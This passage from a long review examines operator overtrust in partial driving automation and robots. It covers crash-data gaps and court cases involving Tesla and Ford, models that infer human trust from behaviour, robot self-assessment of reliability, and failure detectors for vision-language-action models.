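The cars' data had gaps too. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored BlueCruise's data recorded nothing about the crash. In Philadelphia, the same kind of module saved only the last two seconds before impact. That was too little to show when the swerving car left the Ford's lane, and so how long the Ford's driver could see the Elantra. Investigators also needed Ford, whose system they were investigating, to help decrypt the data. The NTSB says that without this help they could not have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

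### Crashes without a count of safe trips

Crash records alone, however complete, can't show how much overtrust raises the risk of a crash. Suppose investigators find that drivers had been looking away from the road for a long time in 80 of 100 crashes with partial automation. If drivers do this on 10% of comparable trips that end safely, it is very dangerous. If they do it on 80% of those trips, there is no sign that it makes a crash more likely. Crash investigations supply only the figure for crashes, so the figure for safe trips has to come from studies of ordinary driving.

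When an operator corrects the automation in time, the event also tends to go unreported. Investigators learned of the Mountain View driver's two earlier corrections only because they examined his car after he died. Other drivers may have corrected the same fault there many times, which would be evidence that supervision can work.

The US collects crash reports more widely. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, has required manufacturers to report certain crashes if partial automation was in use within the preceding 30 seconds. The rule covers crashes that kill someone, send someone to a hospital, involve a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, set off an airbag, or leave a vehicle needing a tow. Because of the 30-second window, the reports can include crashes like the one in Katy, where the driver had overridden the automation.

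Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents by the end of 2025, about 85% of the total. Ford had reported 35, and nine other manufacturers had each reported fewer than ten. The NTSB attributes much of this gap to how companies find out about crashes. Tesla learned of 83% of its incidents through telematics, the data a car sends to its manufacturer. Ford's telematics did not transmit whether an airbag had gone off. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted the company.

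By a rough calculation from the NTSB's percentages, leaving out every incident that a company learned of through telematics lowers Tesla's share from about 85% to about 55%. That is still a large share, but without knowing the number of cars and the miles they drove with automation on, we can't tell much from it about whether Teslas crash more often. In 2017, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require manufacturers to report those miles, but the reporting order that followed covers only crashes.

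The public also cannot see some of what NHTSA collects. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) found three more deaths in federal filings and note that redactions limit what anyone outside the agency can learn from them. According to the filings, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was on, but that does not establish that the driver overtrusted it.

Comparing groups of cars avoids some of these problems because it includes cars that did not crash. The NTSB cites an IIHS study that compared Nissan and BMW cars that had partial automation with similar cars that had only crash avoidance features. After adjusting for differences such as headlights, IIHS found no lower crash rate in the cars with partial automation. Distraction may have offset a benefit from steadier steering, or steadier steering may not have reduced crashes at all. The study also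 grouped cars by equipment, and some owners may hardly have used the automation.

### Who is responsible

In Tempe and in both Ford crashes, the NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the failure of the person behind the wheel. Yet all six new recommendations in its 2026 report are for Ford and the federal government. The NTSB reasons that warnings and instructions do little to keep drivers attentive, so it is better to design systems that keep them involved. The recommendations are consistent with the findings as long as something can cause a crash without being the best thing to change to prevent the next one.

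Courts have to divide responsibility more explicitly than investigators do. In April 2019, a driver in Florida using Tesla's Autopilot bent down to pick up a phone. The car ran through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and held it liable for about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

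The judge refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and the case went to a federal appeals court. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026)). The cut would lower the total from about $243 million to about $172 million and leave the finding of fault in place. The states argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the award exceeds a limit in Florida law.

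The jury's 33% is a judgement about responsibility and does not measure how much Tesla's design or marketing affected the driver's trust. A second case would have tested the marketing more directly. A driver died in California in 2023 when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, hit a parked fire truck. The judge called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Tesla settled on confidential terms before a jury could hear the case. *Tesla Quietly Settles Suit Over Pedestrian Killed By FSD* (DaSilva, 2026) reported in June that Tesla had also settled a suit over a pedestrian killed by a car using Full Self-Driving.

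NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. As of July 2026, it had two open investigations of Full Self-Driving, according to the Associated Press. One, which began in 2025, concerns 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws. The other began in 2024, after crashes in which the software failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. NHTSA moved that investigation to a more advanced stage in 2026, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. A driver who gets no warning in fog may overtrust the car by relying on it as much as in clear weather.

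## Models that infer an operator's trust from behaviour

If a car's software could estimate how much the driver trusts it, it could give a timely warning to a driver who relies on the car as much in fog as in clear weather. Asking drivers how much they trust the car would interrupt their driving, and their answers could be misleading. Rezaei Khavas (2021), in *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, notes that people may give the answers they think the experimenter wants, and may report more trust in a robot than they would show if something were at stake.

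Researchers who want a running estimate of an operator's trust try to infer it from the robot's record of its own successes and failures and of when the operator takes over.

### Trust as a hidden variable

These models usually combine a rule for how trust changes with a rule for how trust affects behaviour. Trust rises when the robot succeeds and falls when it fails, and an operator with low trust is more likely to take over. Software can predict the operator's trust from the robot's record, then correct the prediction based on what the operator does.

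*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used this structure with 21 people in a driving simulator. The automated car met pedestrians, obstacles and oncoming trucks, and the driver could take over each time. The model gave the driver's trust a value from one to seven. How the car handled an incident could change that value, which changed the chance of a takeover at the next one. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes a table-clearing robot that used a similar model to choose which objects to pick up.

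A version with only two levels of trust, high and low, makes the mechanism easier to see. For *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025), people took the part of a hospital worker who could either send a robot to deliver medicine or steer it by remote control. The robot succeeded in 75% of the deliveries it made alone. After a failure, it displayed a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial that it was at fault. The researchers fitted their model to 16 people, who each completed 60 trials, and obtained these probabilities:

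| What happened in the trial | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeded | 100% | 21% |
| Robot failed, short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Robot failed, long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Robot failed, apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Robot failed, denial | 88% | 0% |
| Person steered the robot | 14% | 0% |

The differences between the messages are uncertain because there would have been only about 60 failures for each message even if participants had sent the robot out alone every time.

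The model also estimates how trust affected people's choices. When trust was high, people left easy deliveries to the robot every time and difficult ones 91% of the time. When trust was low, they did so 51% and 46% of the time. Leaving a delivery to the robot is therefore only weak evidence of trust, because it is about twice as likely with high trust as with low. Taking over a difficult delivery is stronger evidence of distrust, because it is about six times as likely with low trust as with high (54% against 9%). If other operators behave similarly, a robot will detect distrust more easily than overtrust.

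Even a simple choice is hard to interpret in this experiment. Participants earned 50 points when the robot succeeded alone, lost 100 when it failed, and earned 30 for steering it themselves. Sending out a robot that succeeds 75% of the time earns 12.5 points on average, so steering was always the better choice for the score. Sending the robot alone would maximize a participant's expected score only if they thought it would succeed more than about 87% of the time. Choices attributed to high trust in the model may reflect overtrust, but they may also partly reflect a preference for the easier option, since steering took effort and everyone received the same $12 for taking part.

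### Estimating the probability of overtrust

Software can use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that an operator is overtrusting from the operator's inaction. Suppose an overtrusting operator intervenes at 10% of risky moments and a calibrated operator at 60%. With no reason to favour either explanation, the software starts by assigning each a probability of 50%. If the operator then does nothing at a risky moment, the odds of overtrust rise from 1 to 2.25, because an overtrusting operator would do nothing 90% of the time and a calibrated one 40% of the time. Odds of 2.25 correspond to a 69% probability of overtrust.

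Each further risky moment when the operator doesn't intervene multiplies the odds of overtrust by 2.25. After five such moments in total, the odds are about 58 to one, a probability of about 98%.

This result is so confident only because the calculation allows just two explanations. Suppose the operator might instead be distracted, and that distracted operators also intervene at 10% of risky moments, whatever they think of the robot. If the three explanations start out equally likely, the result is very different:

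| Risky moments without an intervention | Probability of overtrust, two explanations | Probability of overtrust, three explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 69% | 41% |
| 3 | 92% | 48% |
| 5 | 98% | 50% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

The software can rule out a calibrated, attentive operator, but it cannot separate overtrust from distraction however long it waits, because both predict the same behaviour. Some operators may also do nothing because they can see that the robot is coping. If these operators intervene equally rarely and start out equally likely, the probability of overtrust after five moments is only about 33%. A distracted operator needs an alert, an overtrusting one needs to learn what the robot can't do, and one who has judged the situation correctly needs nothing. Evidence such as where the operator is looking could help to separate these cases.

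The calculation also treats the five moments as independent. If all five occurred during one phone call, they provide little more evidence than a single moment would, and the probability with two explanations should be closer to 69% than to 98%. Someone also has to supply the 10% and the 60%, and to measure them, researchers would need to watch operators whose overtrust they had already established in some other way.

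### OPTIMo

Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek presented the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo) in 2015. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) calls it pioneering, and other researchers have extended it to teams of robots. Xu (2016) gives the fullest account in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*. The robot was a simulated drone that used a camera to follow coastlines, highways and forest paths, and its operator could take over steering with a gamepad.

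OPTIMo treats trust as a hidden number between 0 and 1, which it can update every three seconds from five kinds of data:

- the drone's performance, meaning the share of camera frames in which its software found a boundary to follow;
- whether the operator steered;
- whether the operator had a reason to steer that was unrelated to trust, such as a switch to a new boundary;
- button presses with which the operator reported that trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same;
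- the operator's occasional ratings of their trust on a continuous scale.

The update starts with a prediction:

expected trust = previous trust + *b* + *w* × performance + *d* × change in performance

The constants *b*, *w* and *d* differ from person to person. For Xu's example participant, they were −0.0089, 0.0153 and 0.0029. Three seconds of perfect performance therefore raised this person's expected trust by 0.0064. If the drone then lost the boundary, the first three seconds of failure lowered expected trust by 0.0118, and each three seconds after that lowered it by 0.0089. Xu found that many other participants also lost trust faster than they gained it.

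OPTIMo then checks the prediction against what the operator did. It divides the trust scale into 300 levels and calculates how likely the operator's actions and reports would be at each one. For the same participant, a steady trust of 0.8 gave a 99.6% chance of intervening, while a steady trust of 0.9 gave almost no chance. If this person left the drone alone, the estimate would shift towards the higher levels. When the evidence conflicts, for instance when the drone keeps failing but the operator keeps reporting more trust, the estimate can have two peaks. This is more informative than an average that fits neither possibility.

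The third item in the list keeps OPTIMo from treating every intervention as a sign of low trust, but the model has no similar way to account for inaction. An operator who does nothing because they are distracted will look like one who trusts the drone. The Bayesian example with two explanations has the same gap.

To train and test the model, Xu recruited 21 robotics researchers, most of them graduate students. Each supervised the drone for ten sessions of about a minute and rated their trust after each one. Xu fitted a separate model to each person's first five sessions and used it to predict the other five.

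The average error in the predicted ratings was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.12 in a version that updated only once per session. Personalised versions of two earlier models had larger errors, 0.32 and 0.76, when they used similar information. But one of those models had an error of only 0.14 when Xu fitted a single formula to everyone and added an outside measure of the drone's performance. Xu did not include the simplest comparison, a prediction that each person's trust stays at their last rating.

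OPTIMo's predicted ratings correlated significantly with the real ones for only a third of the participants. With five ratings per person, a correlation has to be very strong to count as significant, so the model may have worked for some of the others. However, adding up the button presses gave a significant correlation for slightly more people (38%). OPTIMo also used those presses to predict the ratings, so the test doesn't show how accurate its predictions would be if they were based on behaviour alone.

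Predictions of interventions are harder to judge. OPTIMo's predictions of whether the example participant would steer were correct 72% of the time. If this person steered in 28% of the three-second periods, a model that always predicted "no" would have done equally well.

Xu's data present a more basic difficulty. Participants went through the same scenes twice and intervened about as often the second time, but their trust ratings changed significantly. Interventions alone would not have revealed that change.

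Xu aimed to help robots keep their operators' trust, not to detect overtrust. When estimated trust fell sharply, the drone slowed down and steered more smoothly, partly to prompt the operator to help. When trust rose, the drone only returned to its normal behaviour, whether or not the trust was warranted.

### Differences in how trust rises and falls

Some people lose trust in a robot after one failure and take a long time to regain it, while others barely react. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, tried to capture this with a switched linear model, which applies one formula while a robot is doing badly and another while it is doing well. In simplified form, both are:

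next trust = *a* × current trust + *b* × performance + *g*

Here *a* is how much of the current trust carries over, *b* is the effect of the robot's performance, and *g* is a constant. All three can change when performance goes from bad to good. Additional rules keep trust between 0% and 100%.

The 51 participants supervised a simulated group of robots searching for 30 survivors. They used a slider to set how far apart the robots spread, which traded speed against the chance of spotting someone. They also did subtractions as a secondary task. Performance was defined as the rate at which the robots had recently found survivors, minus half their average rate so far. Participants pressed buttons when their trust changed, and each press changed their recorded trust by five percentage points. If they reported nothing for 45 seconds, the simulation paused.

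Williams and colleagues fitted the model to each person and then grouped people whose values of *a* were similar. They found three types of response:

| Type | Share of people | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| "Ambivalent" | 59.2% | Trust rises and falls at similar rates |
| "Pessimistic" | 32.6% | Quick to lose trust, slow to gain it |
| "Optimistic" | 8.2% | Quick to gain trust, slow to lose it |

The optimistic type should worry a designer most, because these people's trust would stay high for longer after a robot became unreliable. But the percentages match 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, so this group probably had only four members. A group that small can show that such responses occur, but not how common they are.

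The names also suggest more psychological insight than the numbers support. In the formulas for the pessimistic type, *b* is negative, so finding more survivors lowers the predicted trust if all else is equal. While the robots are doing badly, *a* is 0.988 and *g* is 0.932, so someone of this type with 50% trust would gain a little trust at every step of a failing search. Perhaps few people of this type ever trusted the robots that little, which would have left little data for fitting the model at that level.

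The researchers fitted the models to each participant's first full session and tested them on the second. A single model for everyone had the largest worst-case error. The models for the pessimistic and optimistic types had smaller worst-case errors than the individual models, which Williams and colleagues attribute to the individual models fitting quirks of the first session. Pooling data from similar people is a sensible way to reduce this problem. Group size could also explain some of the difference, because the largest error among four people will usually be smaller than the largest among 51.

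These predictions were based on the robots' performance rather than on how the supervisors moved the slider, so they test the rule for how trust changes but not whether software can infer trust from behaviour. Williams and colleagues leave to future research an onboard observer that would estimate the supervisor's trust during the work and adjust the robots accordingly.

### Scoring overrides by what they prevent

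An alternative is to judge whether an operator takes over when it is worth doing, without estimating what the operator believes. Freedy, De Visser and colleagues proposed such a measure for soldiers who supervise armed ground robots in *Mixed Initiative Team Performance Assessment System (MITPAS) For Training and Operation* (2007). It compares a soldier's decisions with those of a rational operator, who weighs how likely the robot is to fail and how serious a failure would be.

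For each trial, they multiply the chance that the robot fails by the cost of failure, which gives the expected loss from leaving it in control. They add up these losses and divide by the number of times the operator overrode the robot:

score = total expected loss ÷ number of overrides

In one model, an operator who rarely overrides a robot with a high expected loss is overtrusting it, and one who often overrides a robot with a low expected loss is undertrusting it. One suggested way to decide what is appropriate in between is to record an expert and measure how far other operators depart from the expert's pattern.

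Suppose the expected losses add up to 40 points. An operator who overrides the robot 20 times scores 2, and one who overrides it twice scores 20. An operator who never overrides it has no score, because the formula divides by zero. This is a problem because that operator could be the most overtrusting.

Freedy and colleagues tried the measure on one operator and plotted the scores against the number of overrides. The trials formed three clusters, which they labelled overtrust, under-trust and proper trust. They did no statistical tests. The number of overrides affects the score, so trials with few overrides would tend to have high scores even if the operator had overridden the robot at random.

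Even so, the approach has two advantages over estimating trust. It accounts for how much harm a failure does, as Wagner, Borenstein and Howard's definition of overtrust requires, and a trainer can act on the result without knowing why the operator failed to step in. But it measures reliance, even though its labels refer to trust. It also needs the robot's real chance of failure, which an experimenter can set in a simulation but a robot at work would have to estimate.

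### New people, new tasks and rare failures

Models fitted to one group of people may predict others poorly. Before building OPTIMo, Xu fitted a single formula to a group of drone operators and tested it on people left out of the fitting. For 95% of them, the formula could be expected to predict changes in trust to within 0.37 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a typical failure changes trust by much less than that. Changes in trust were more closely related to participants' backgrounds and attitudes than to events during the session, so Xu decided to fit OPTIMo to each person.

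OPTIMo models each operator individually, and it needed five sessions from each one, with frequent button presses, before it could make predictions. Williams and colleagues hope that sorting new operators into types will take less time, but they tested their types on the same people they had used to define them. It remains unclear how long a robot would have to watch a new operator before it could choose the right type.

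These models are also hard to apply to new tasks. Xu expects OPTIMo to suit other work because performance and intervention can be defined for most tasks, but set some of its values by hand for a boundary-following task. The model of Williams and colleagues measures performance by the number of survivors found. OPTIMo's performance measure also treats every lost boundary the same, although in Xu's earlier experiment the amount that trust changed depended on why the drone had gone wrong.

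The experiments also involved frequent failures, whereas overtrust is most likely to develop when failures are rare. The delivery robot failed on a quarter of its solo deliveries. A driver may go hundreds of miles without having to correct the car, and those miles provide little evidence of whether the driver would correct it in time. For Xu's example participant, about eight minutes of perfect performance would raise expected trust in OPTIMo's formula from 0 to its maximum of 1, if no other evidence contradicted it. The formula therefore cannot represent any growth in trust between ten minutes of perfect flight by the drone and ten months of it.

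Rare events can also lead a model to the wrong conclusion. The Mountain View driver corrected both of the earlier swerves that investigators found in his car's data. With the two explanations and the rates from the Bayesian example, each correction divides the odds of overtrust by six, so two would have lowered the probability from 50% to about 3% four days before he died. That estimate may have been right, since he had told a friend about the fault, but it would have given no warning that he might not be watching the next time.

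### Whether one number can stand for trust

All the models in this section that estimate trust use a single value for each operator. That value cannot show whether a driver like the one in San Antonio trusts the car only with moving traffic or with stopped cars too. Yu and colleagues partly allow for this by letting the chance of a takeover depend on the kind of incident, but their model still gives the driver one level of trust for pedestrians, obstacles and trucks. Estimating trust separately for each situation would be more realistic but would leave less data for each estimate.

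Trust may also have parts that are unrelated to reliability. Rezaei Khavas describes research that separates trust in a robot's performance from moral trust, which concerns whether the robot is sincere and ethical. In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) question whether people trust robots at all in the sense that sociologists use the word. They argue that a robot can disappoint someone but can't betray them, so researchers may really be studying reliance. Trust in performance is probably enough for detecting overtrust in a drone or a car, since the danger comes from what the operator expects the machine to do. A companion robot that asks for personal information might need to consider moral trust as well.

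Even trust in a robot's performance can combine different beliefs. In a separate experiment by Freedy and colleagues, 12 people supervised robots of low, medium and high competence. Over five trials, their trust in the least competent robot rose from 58 to 78, although the robot had not improved. They had learned to compensate for its poor aim by driving it closer to its targets. The researchers suggest that people came to trust the robot to make the mistakes they expected. If so, the higher rating reflected a better understanding of the robot, and a system that classified it as growing overtrust would have been wrong.

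OPTIMo's estimates are also not on the same scale as reliability. Xu's example participant would almost certainly have taken over at a steady trust of 0.8, which would be odd if 0.8 meant that the participant believed the drone succeeds 80% of the time. By the same participant's formula, expected trust rises whenever the drone finds the boundary in more than about 58% of frames, so trust in a drone that did so in 70% of frames would eventually reach the top of the scale if nothing else lowered it. A robot therefore cannot measure overtrust by subtracting its reliability from OPTIMo's estimate. It would need an estimate of how often the operator expects it to succeed at the current task, which none of these models provides.

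## Tests of how well a robot can judge its own reliability

A robot that compares its operator's trust with its own reliability needs a figure for the current task and conditions, because an average over all its past tasks can hide overtrust. Suppose a delivery robot has made 1,000 trips, 100 of them in fog:

| Weather | Trips | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900 | 850 | 94% |
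| Fog | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

An operator who always expects a 90% success rate overestimates the robot's reliability in fog by 40 percentage points. A robot that compared this expectation only with its overall success rate, which is also 90%, would find no overtrust.

Vision-language-action models are robot controllers that turn camera images and an instruction in words into movements. *SAFE* (2025), which introduces a failure detector of the same name, reports that these models succeed in up to 80–90% of attempts at tasks they were trained on, but only 30–60% of attempts at new ones.

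### Success records for each condition

The simplest remedy is to keep a separate record for each condition, but each record gathers data slowly. If a robot has succeeded on five of ten foggy trips, its true success rate in fog could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Conditions also combine, so five yes-or-no conditions, such as fog, darkness and a wet road, make 32 combinations, and the robot will have encountered some of them rarely or never.

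A robot can make better use of its records by looking for past tasks that resemble the current one. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) describes two earlier methods of this kind. Dutta and Nelson's robot measures how similar a task is to previous ones and predicts how long it will take. Burghouts and colleagues' robot asks a person about its competence if it does not recognise its surroundings. Both robots assess themselves before the task starts, so they would miss changes that happen during it, such as fog rolling in.

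### Checking the robot's working assumptions

Assumption-alignment tracking, Cao and colleagues' own method, updates the robot's estimate of its chance of finishing on time during the task. The designers list the assumptions the robot's software makes, such as that the camera image is clear and the wheels turn at the expected speed. They write a small program to check each assumption, and others to measure progress. The robot then finds past moments with similar check results and bases its estimate on what happened next.

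Cao and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots in mazes and on a real robot arm that had 300 seconds to arrange nine blocks on a table. The arm did 30 training runs and 30 test runs, and the experimenters altered the camera's settings in 20 of each. For all three robots, the estimated chance of success was much lower, on average, in runs that went on to fail. The assumption checks separated successes from failures earlier than the progress checks did.

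The most informative tests changed the conditions partway through. When a simulated robot's camera became noisy after a minute, the estimate based on assumptions fell at once, but the estimate based on progress took much longer to fall because the robot had done well until then. Desai and colleagues similarly found that people's trust fell less when a robot's reliability dropped late in a run than when it dropped early.

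But the assumption checks failed in two other tests. In one, the experimenters damaged a simulated robot's steering more severely than in any training run. The checks detected the fault, but the robot kept predicting success for some time because it had no similar experience. In the other, a person moved each block just as the arm reached for it. The check for moving objects did not work properly, so the assumption-based estimate stayed high, while the progress-based one predicted failure within about 40 seconds. Using both kinds of check therefore seems wise, although each scenario appears to have been run only once.

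The method is also laborious. For one of the simulated robots, the self-assessment took over 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the software that drove the robot. Cao and colleagues left out a check on the arm's camera calibration because it was too hard to do in real time. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) warn that the number of assumptions behind a sophisticated robot can be "staggeringly large".

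In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023) add a second estimate of whether the robot's prediction about itself is correct. This could help when the robot's predictions tend to be wrong in recognisable circumstances, but the second estimate also has to be learned from past cases.

### Machine self-confidence

Another approach is to examine the robot's decision-making and summarise how well it suits the task. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) calls this summary machine self-confidence. The framework has five factors: whether the robot has interpreted the command correctly, how well its model fits the world, how good its planning is, how likely a good outcome is, and how it has performed before. When Cao and colleagues reviewed this work in 2023, they described methods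 for measuring only two of the factors, planning quality and likely outcome.

A robot can estimate the likely outcome of a task by simulating it. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), a robot ran 100 simulations of each task and compared the good results with the bad ones. It then told its human partner how confident it was, using phrases such as "good confidence in navigating to the goal".

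The weakness of this method is that the simulation shares the robot's assumptions. If the simulation contains no fog, the robot could succeed in all 100 simulated trips and then fail half of the real ones. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, partly address this by having the robot reassess its confidence whenever its observations depart from its model's predictions. They tested this reassessment in a simulated delivery task. It should help with fog that changes the sensor readings, but not with an error that leaves them looking normal.

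### Calibration of confidence scores

Confidence scores need to be checked against the robot's actual success rate, whatever method produces them. The scores are calibrated if the two match, so that the robot succeeds at 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence, for example. If it succeeds at only 60 of 100 such tasks, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Calibration alone is not enough to detect overtrust. If the delivery robot reported 90% confidence before every trip, its score would be perfectly calibrated over the 1,000 trips but 40 points too high in fog. The score must also be higher for tasks likely to succeed than for tasks likely to fail, a property called resolution. Lee and See argued that human trust also needs resolution as well as a correct average.

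Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested four such models in simulation, with 500 attempts at each set of tasks. Their confidence score was the average probability the model assigned to its chosen movements. The score's calibration improved until about halfway through an attempt, then levelled off or got worse. One reason is that a model can assign high probability to its next movement when the task is already lost, for example after the robot knocks over a bottle that it cannot pick up again.

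Averaging the confidence score over 20 rewordings of the same instruction reduced the calibration error by up to about 40%. Zollo and Zemel caution that all the tests were run in simulation, mostly on familiar kinds of task.

*SAFE* tests a similar score on OpenVLA, one of the same four models, with poor results. Given one failed and one successful attempt picked at random, random guessing would rank the failure as riskier 50% of the time. The score did so 44% of the time on familiar tasks and 52% on new ones. A score can therefore be close to the average success rate and still not identify which attempts will fail.

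### Failure detectors for learned robots

The SAFE detector is a small neural network that uses the robot model's internal activity to produce a failure score. It is trained on attempts labelled as successes or failures. In simulation, one version scored failed attempts higher than successful ones 81% of the time on familiar tasks and 78% on new ones. However, these figures use the highest score from the whole attempt, so a score that rises only after the failure has happened still counts.

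Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, set a stricter test. They trained their detector, VLA-TuG, only on the part of each failed attempt before things went wrong, and counted a failure as caught only if the alarm came no later than the failure itself. The user chooses a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum detection rate, and the method looks for an alarm threshold that meets both. In simulation, it gave these results:

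| Maximum false-alarm rate | Familiar tasks: failures caught in time | Familiar tasks: false alarms | New tasks: failures caught in time | New tasks: false alarms | Runs with a usable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58% | 10% | 37% | 16% | 7 of 14 |
| 30% | 68% | 15% | 51% | 25% | 7 of 14 |
| 50% | 85% | 31% | 78% | 59% | 10 of 14 |

The false-alarm columns show the share of successful attempts that set off the alarm. Some runs had no usable threshold because the data could not support both limits, which is useful to know before anyone relies on the detector.

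In the bottom row, false alarms on new tasks exceeded the 50% limit. The statistical guarantee holds only if new attempts resemble those used to set the threshold, but warnings matter most when they differ. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on SAFE to address this problem.

More than half of the attempts in this data were failures. On a more reliable robot, a detector with the same rates would also give a larger share of false alarms. If a robot failed 100 of 1,000 attempts at new tasks, a detector that performed as in the top row would give 37 timely warnings and about 140 false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley expect operators to start ignoring an alarm that is false this often.

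VLA-TuG did worse on a real robot arm. Podolinsky and colleagues' overall score for timely detection runs from 0 to 100, and random alarms would score about 20. VLA-TuG scored 48 on familiar tasks but 26 on new ones, which is barely better than chance. These figures are noisy because each run had few successful attempts to set a threshold from.

An alarm counts as timely even if it sounds at the moment of failure, which may be too late for a person to act. More than half of the real arm's failures were failed grasps, which happened on average 4.7 seconds into the attempt. Software could pause the arm immediately, but an operator busy with something else would first have to look up and work out what was wrong.

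*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector meant to give early warning of failure. It monitors only the model's planned movements, not its internal activity, and looks for large movements and plans that keep changing. Using only the first quarter of each simulated attempt, it ranked failures as riskier than successes about 76% of the time. On a real humanoid robot, it correctly gave an alarm for a failure or stayed silent for a success in 11 of 24 trials. Two rival detectors were right in one and five trials, but tossing a coin would be right in 12 on average. The test was hard because the detector had been trained only in simulation and on a different robot.

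In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) designed a detector that needs no examples of failures, which are hard to collect. It gives an alarm if the model's internal activity is unusual compared with its training data, or if its successive plans are inconsistent. They tested it on six real-world tasks with two models. Their timing score is roughly the fraction of a failed attempt that passes before the alarm, with a missed failure counting as the whole attempt. It ranged from 0.08 on a stacking task to 0.49 on a task with cups. A low score does not necessarily mean that the alarm came before the failure, because the score counts from the start of the attempt.

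It is unclear which detector is best. Huang and colleagues found that ActProbe beat SAFE on new tasks, but Podolinsky and colleagues found that it performed much worse than SAFE in every simulated comparison. The two groups used different tasks and measures, and each paper reports better overall results for its own detector.

None of these detectors directly provides the robot's probability of failure, which is needed to identify overtrust. A failure score of 0.7 does not necessarily mean a 70% chance of failure, so developers would have to calibrate the score for the robot's operating conditions before comparing it with what an operator expects.

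### Mistaking silence for success

All of these methods need records of which past attempts succeeded. Experimenters can supply them in a laboratory, but a robot at work may have only its operator's behaviour as evidence. The robot could mislabel attempts if it simply counts each intervention as a failure and everything else as a success.

Suppose a robot fails 40 of 100 tasks, so its true reliability is 60%, and two operators each supervise the same 100 tasks:

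| Operator | Failures stopped | Failures missed | Robot's estimate of its reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 36 | 4 | 64% |
| Overtrusting | 10 | 30 | 90% |

If the overtrusting operator expects the robot to succeed 90% of the time and it actually succeeds 60% of the time, their trust is 30 points too high. But the robot also estimates its reliability at 90%, so it calculates a gap of zero. Its estimate rises as an operator stops fewer failures, so the error is largest with the operators whose overtrust most needs detecting. If the robot also inferred trust from interventions, its estimates of trust and reliability would rise together.

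The same mistake can hide under-trust. If an operator stops all 40 tasks that would have failed and 20 that would have succeeded, the robot estimates its reliability at 40%, which seems to justify the operator's low opinion of it.

The mistake also adds errors to the training data. With the overtrusting operator, 30 of the 90 tasks recorded as successes are failures, and a robot trained on those records would learn to repeat the failures.

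Some methods that use interventions are more exposed to this problem than others. Cao and colleagues describe a model by Kuhn and colleagues that learns from a self-driving car's past trips to predict disengagements, the moments when the automation stops driving. The forecast is useful, but as an estimate of reliability it would leave out every failure that did not lead to a disengagement.

Other methods use people's interventions to improve the robot. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes a method by Spencer and colleagues that changes the robot's behaviour in situations similar to those in which a person intervened. A failure would not prompt this correction if nobody intervened.

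*MILE* (2025) takes a more careful approach and models when and how people intervene. In a study with a real robot, its model predicted interventions better than a rule that always predicted no intervention. In principle, such a model could account for an operator who rarely steps in. But a robot can't tell how often it fails from interventions alone. Ten interventions in 100 tasks could mean that the robot fails ten times and the operator catches every failure, or that it fails 40 times and the operator catches a quarter of them.

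People may also miss some kinds of failure more than others. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot while it was learning, and they tended to step in when its progress stalled. If other operators do the same, they may rarely step in when a robot moves smoothly towards the wrong result.

To avoid this mistake, the robot needs evidence of success that does not depend on whether its operator stepped in. A delivery robot could ask the recipient to confirm that the right parcel arrived, and a warehouse could weigh each box after a robot packs it. Okamura and Yamada did not face this problem in their drone experiment because they knew the simulated drone's reliability in advance.

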